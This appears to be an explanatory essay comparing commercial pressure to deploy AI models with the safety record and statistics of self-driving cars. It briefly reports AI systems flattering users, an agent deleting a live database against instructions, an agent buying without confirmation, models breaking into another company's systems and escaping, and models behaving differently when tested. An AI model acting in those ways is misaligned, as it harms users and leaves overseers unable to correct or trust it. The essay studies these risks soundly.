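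Her fourth lesson was that AI needs constant maintenance because the world keeps changing. In March 2023, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. The car's software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had rejected the laser data that showed the true position. AI developers update their models often, but an update can also remove a protection, as happened when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter its users.

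Many machines can fail together. About 20 Cruise cars once lost their connection to the company's remote staff at the same time and trapped a driver among them. A popular AI model could cause a similar problem on a much larger scale, because every copy has the same faults.

Cummings also contrasted language models, which "may give you nonsense," with self-driving cars, which "can kill you," but that contrast is now out of date. Since she wrote that, OpenAI's models have broken into another company's systems, and families have sued over deaths that they blame on ChatGPT. No court has yet decided whether the chatbot caused those deaths, but developers can no longer assume that a model's mistakes will only produce bad text.

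She opposed banning or even pausing AI in cars, but wanted regulators to set limits and issue permits. She predicted that without regulation and clear standards, self-driving companies would "cut corners" to reach the market quickly.

### Selling a product that is often wrong

Human drivers set a very high safety standard for self-driving cars to match. Steven Shladover, a transport engineer, calculated in Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations* that Americans have one fatal crash in about 3.6 million hours of driving and one injury crash in about 61,000 hours. An AI office assistant that made one serious mistake every 10,000 hours would be a remarkable product, but a car that injured someone that often would have injury crashes at about six times the human rate.

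Companies can sell a language model long before it reaches that standard, because users can check its answers and discard bad ones. Users supervise the model for free, much as the owner of a car with a Level 2 system supervises the system. This works less well for an agent, a model that carries out a task by itself, because the user may see a mistake only after the agent has acted.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that bought something without the user's confirmation. The researchers tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that large gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. Developers have released stronger models since, so the size of the gap may have changed.

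One of their measures shows why a buyer might miss the problem. They run each task several times, calculate (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, and average the result over all tasks. Suppose one agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, and another always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Both succeed 80% of the time, but the first scores 0.36 for consistency and the second scores 1. A buyer can learn which tasks not to give the second agent, but the first might fail at any task.

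This difference both eases and adds to the pressure to deploy. A developer with paying customers does not have to risk the company on one launch, as a robotaxi company may have to when it removes its safety drivers. But the developer can also make money from a model it knows is unreliable, so it gives up revenue each week it delays release to make improvements that customers may not notice.

### Crashes can be counted

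When a self-driving car hurts someone, there is usually damage, a location and a police report. For *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a journalist at the newsletter Understanding AI went through 78 Waymo crashes one by one, using reports that Waymo had filed with NHTSA over seven months. Each crash had caused an injury or set off an airbag. Readers could therefore see what happened in each crash as well as how many there were.

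Harm from a model may leave no such record. Suppose an update to a chatbot with 500 million users pushes one in a million of them into a serious mental health crisis. Those 500 people would be scattered across many countries, and most doctors would see none of them. Some would have become ill anyway, so even a doctor who suspected the chatbot could rarely be sure about a particular patient. A robotaxi company would have lost its permits long before it had seriously injured 500 people.

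Developers may therefore learn about harm late and pay for little of it, which makes an early release more attractive. But some AI incidents are as easy to identify as a crash. The break-in at Hugging Face had a known victim, and OpenAI stopped much of its research afterward. That is some evidence that visible harm makes AI developers more careful too.

### Khosrowshahi on going slower

An AI developer can give a new model to all its existing customers in a day, but robotaxis spread slowly because each new city needs cars, depots and often a permit. Uber offered self-driving rides in seven cities in August 2026 and planned to reach 28 by the end of 2028, according to *‘They’ve Had Their Fair Share of Issues’* (Yildirim, 2026).

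On an earnings call that month, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told analysts that self-driving cars provided less than 0.5% of Uber's trips, whereas by some estimates 20% of search had moved to AI (Uber, 2026). He expected robotaxis to spread more slowly and to be "more deliberate." The first percentage is a share of one company's trips and the second is a share of all search, but the gap is large enough to support his point.

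On the call, Khosrowshahi was mainly forecasting that robotaxis would spread slowly, although he added that "sometimes you got to slow down" to get regulation that lasts. News coverage presented the forecast as advice. His warning about AI concerned a public backlash against data centers, which he thought companies had pushed through too quickly and secretively, and he did not mention dangerous models.

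A slow market also suits Uber. Khosrowshahi told the analysts that it gave the company time to develop partners other than Waymo, and Yildirim notes that Uber was opposing a Waymo-backed bill to allow robotaxis in Washington, D.C. Uber may also be putting some pressure on the self-driving software companies it invests in. Its chief financial officer said these investments typically come with "clear milestones," much as SoftBank's investment in Cruise did.

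Khosrowshahi's comparison is still useful because the value of a lead depends on how quickly a company can expand. A robotaxi company that opens first in Phoenix has not yet won the Atlanta market, so its rivals have time to respond. An AI developer that launches a better model can compete for nearly all of a rival's customers at once, so a delay of even a few weeks looks commercially damaging.

Fast distribution has one advantage for safety, which is that a developer can withdraw an update without recalling anything from users, as OpenAI did with its flattering update. But a developer cannot take back copies of a model that people have downloaded. Developers can also choose to release a model slowly, as OpenAI did when it gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited group first.

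### How many miles would prove that a car is safer?

Self-driving companies can compare their cars' safety with that of human drivers. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* reports 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads that year. A company can use this figure to work out how far its cars must drive to show that they kill fewer people per mile.

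If human drivers have one death per 100 million miles, a fleet that is exactly as dangerous has about a 37% chance of driving 100 million miles without a death. The chance falls to 14% over 200 million miles and 5% over 300 million. So 300 million miles without a death would show with 95% confidence that a real fleet is safer than human drivers, meaning that an equally dangerous fleet would have such a record only one time in 20.

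The general formula is *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *F*), where *n* is the number of miles driven without a death, *C* is the confidence level and *F* is the human death rate per mile. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

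The formula applies only if nobody dies. Each death increases the distance the fleet must drive to show that its death rate is below one per 100 million miles.

| Deaths in the fleet's crashes | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million |
| 1 | 474 million |
| 2 | 630 million |
| 3 | 775 million |

A small improvement in safety is much harder to prove. Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars 20% safer than human drivers would have to travel about 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing it, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. They concluded that companies could not establish safety before launch by test driving alone, and recommended adding simulations, other tests and small pilot services.

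Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver through June 2026, nearly the distance required if there are no deaths. Waymo reached that total partly by running a commercial service, so the evidence came after the launch. The company still considers the distance too short to draw a conclusion about deaths in the places where it operates. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man died in Dallas in August after a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Counting his death regardless of fault would raise the required distance to at least 474 million miles.

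The human death rate also changes. Kalra and Paddock note that it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, self-driving cars would need to drive about 303 million miles without a death, compared with 272 million at the 2025 rate.

People also disagree about which human drivers to compare self-driving cars with. A report from Hunter College and the group Open Plans concluded that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers, although Waymo does far better than the average driver. The newsletter Changing Lanes points out that a single incident makes up a third of the report's statistical case. More driving can at least settle these disputes, because they are about a crash rate.

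### Why a catastrophe has no such sum

Suppose a government would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a developer's models cause a catastrophe. By the same formula, the developer would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that it met this standard.

Running 30,000 copies of a model for one year would not do much to show that it is safe. The calculation for cars treats each mile as a separate trial with the same risk, which is roughly right because most crashes depend on what happens on a particular street. But every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so an attacker who finds a weakness in one copy can use it against all of them. A year of answering customers' questions also reveals little about what the model would do if it were running a laboratory's research.

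Waymo pools the miles driven on all its software releases, which is reasonable if each release is about as safe as the last. But a new AI model may be able to do dangerous things that its predecessor could not, so the predecessor's clean record is little evidence that the new model is safe. Safety tests may not provide that evidence either, because some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

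There is no human record to use as a baseline, and the 1 in 10,000 in this example is only an assumption. Baselines often exist for ordinary mistakes, as when a hospital compares a model's diagnoses with those of its doctors. They are hardest to find for the rare disasters that would matter most.

Aviation faces a similar problem but has a partial solution. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing that a plane meets this target through test flights alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure. Engineers instead analyze how each part can fail and combine the probabilities. AI developers cannot yet do this with much confidence, because they do not understand in enough detail how a model produces its behavior.

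Managers can estimate what a delay would cost but not how much risk it would remove, and this increases the pressure to deploy. If a law required developers to prove that a catastrophe was sufficiently unlikely, the same uncertainty would reduce that pressure, because no developer can currently prove this.

### Models that matter before their release

An unfinished self-driving car gives its maker little besides test data, whereas an AI developer can use an unreleased model right away to write code and help design the next model. Anthropic's business plan depends on this kind of work.

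A developer can benefit from a model without selling it, which may reduce the pressure to sell. But the pressure shifts to decisions that the public cannot see, such as how much access to give the model and how closely to watch it. A company that feared losing a race could hold back a release for months and still use the model to speed up its own work.

Self-driving cars can also be dangerous before launch, as when an Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg during testing. But that car was on a public road, where anyone could see it and the governor could order it off. OpenAI's models, by contrast, were running inside the company when they escaped in July 2026.

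### Harm that nobody could correct

After Elaine Herzberg's death, Uber could still make similar deaths less likely. Some of the harms that people fear most from AI would leave no such opportunity. For example, if humans permanently lost control of very capable AI systems, there might be no one able to fix the fault. People disagree about how likely this is. Cummings dismissed as "Chicken Littles" those who claimed in 2023 that machines could already outsmart humans.

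The prospect of such a disaster should make developers more cautious, because they and their shareholders would suffer too, but a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a month of extra tests would remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that would destroy a company worth $1.5 trillion and cost the world $150 trillion. The tests are worth $150 million to the shareholders and $15 billion to the world. If the delay costs the company $500 million, its shareholders are better off financially without the tests, even though the world would gain from them.

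Managers may care about more than their shareholders' interests and give a catastrophe far more weight than it has in this calculation. OpenAI paused its training twice in 2026 without waiting for a death. But fear of a less careful rival can make rushing seem safer. An AI executive can believe that a competitor would endanger everyone, which is a much stronger reason to rush than Travis Kalanick's fear that a competitor would ruin Uber.
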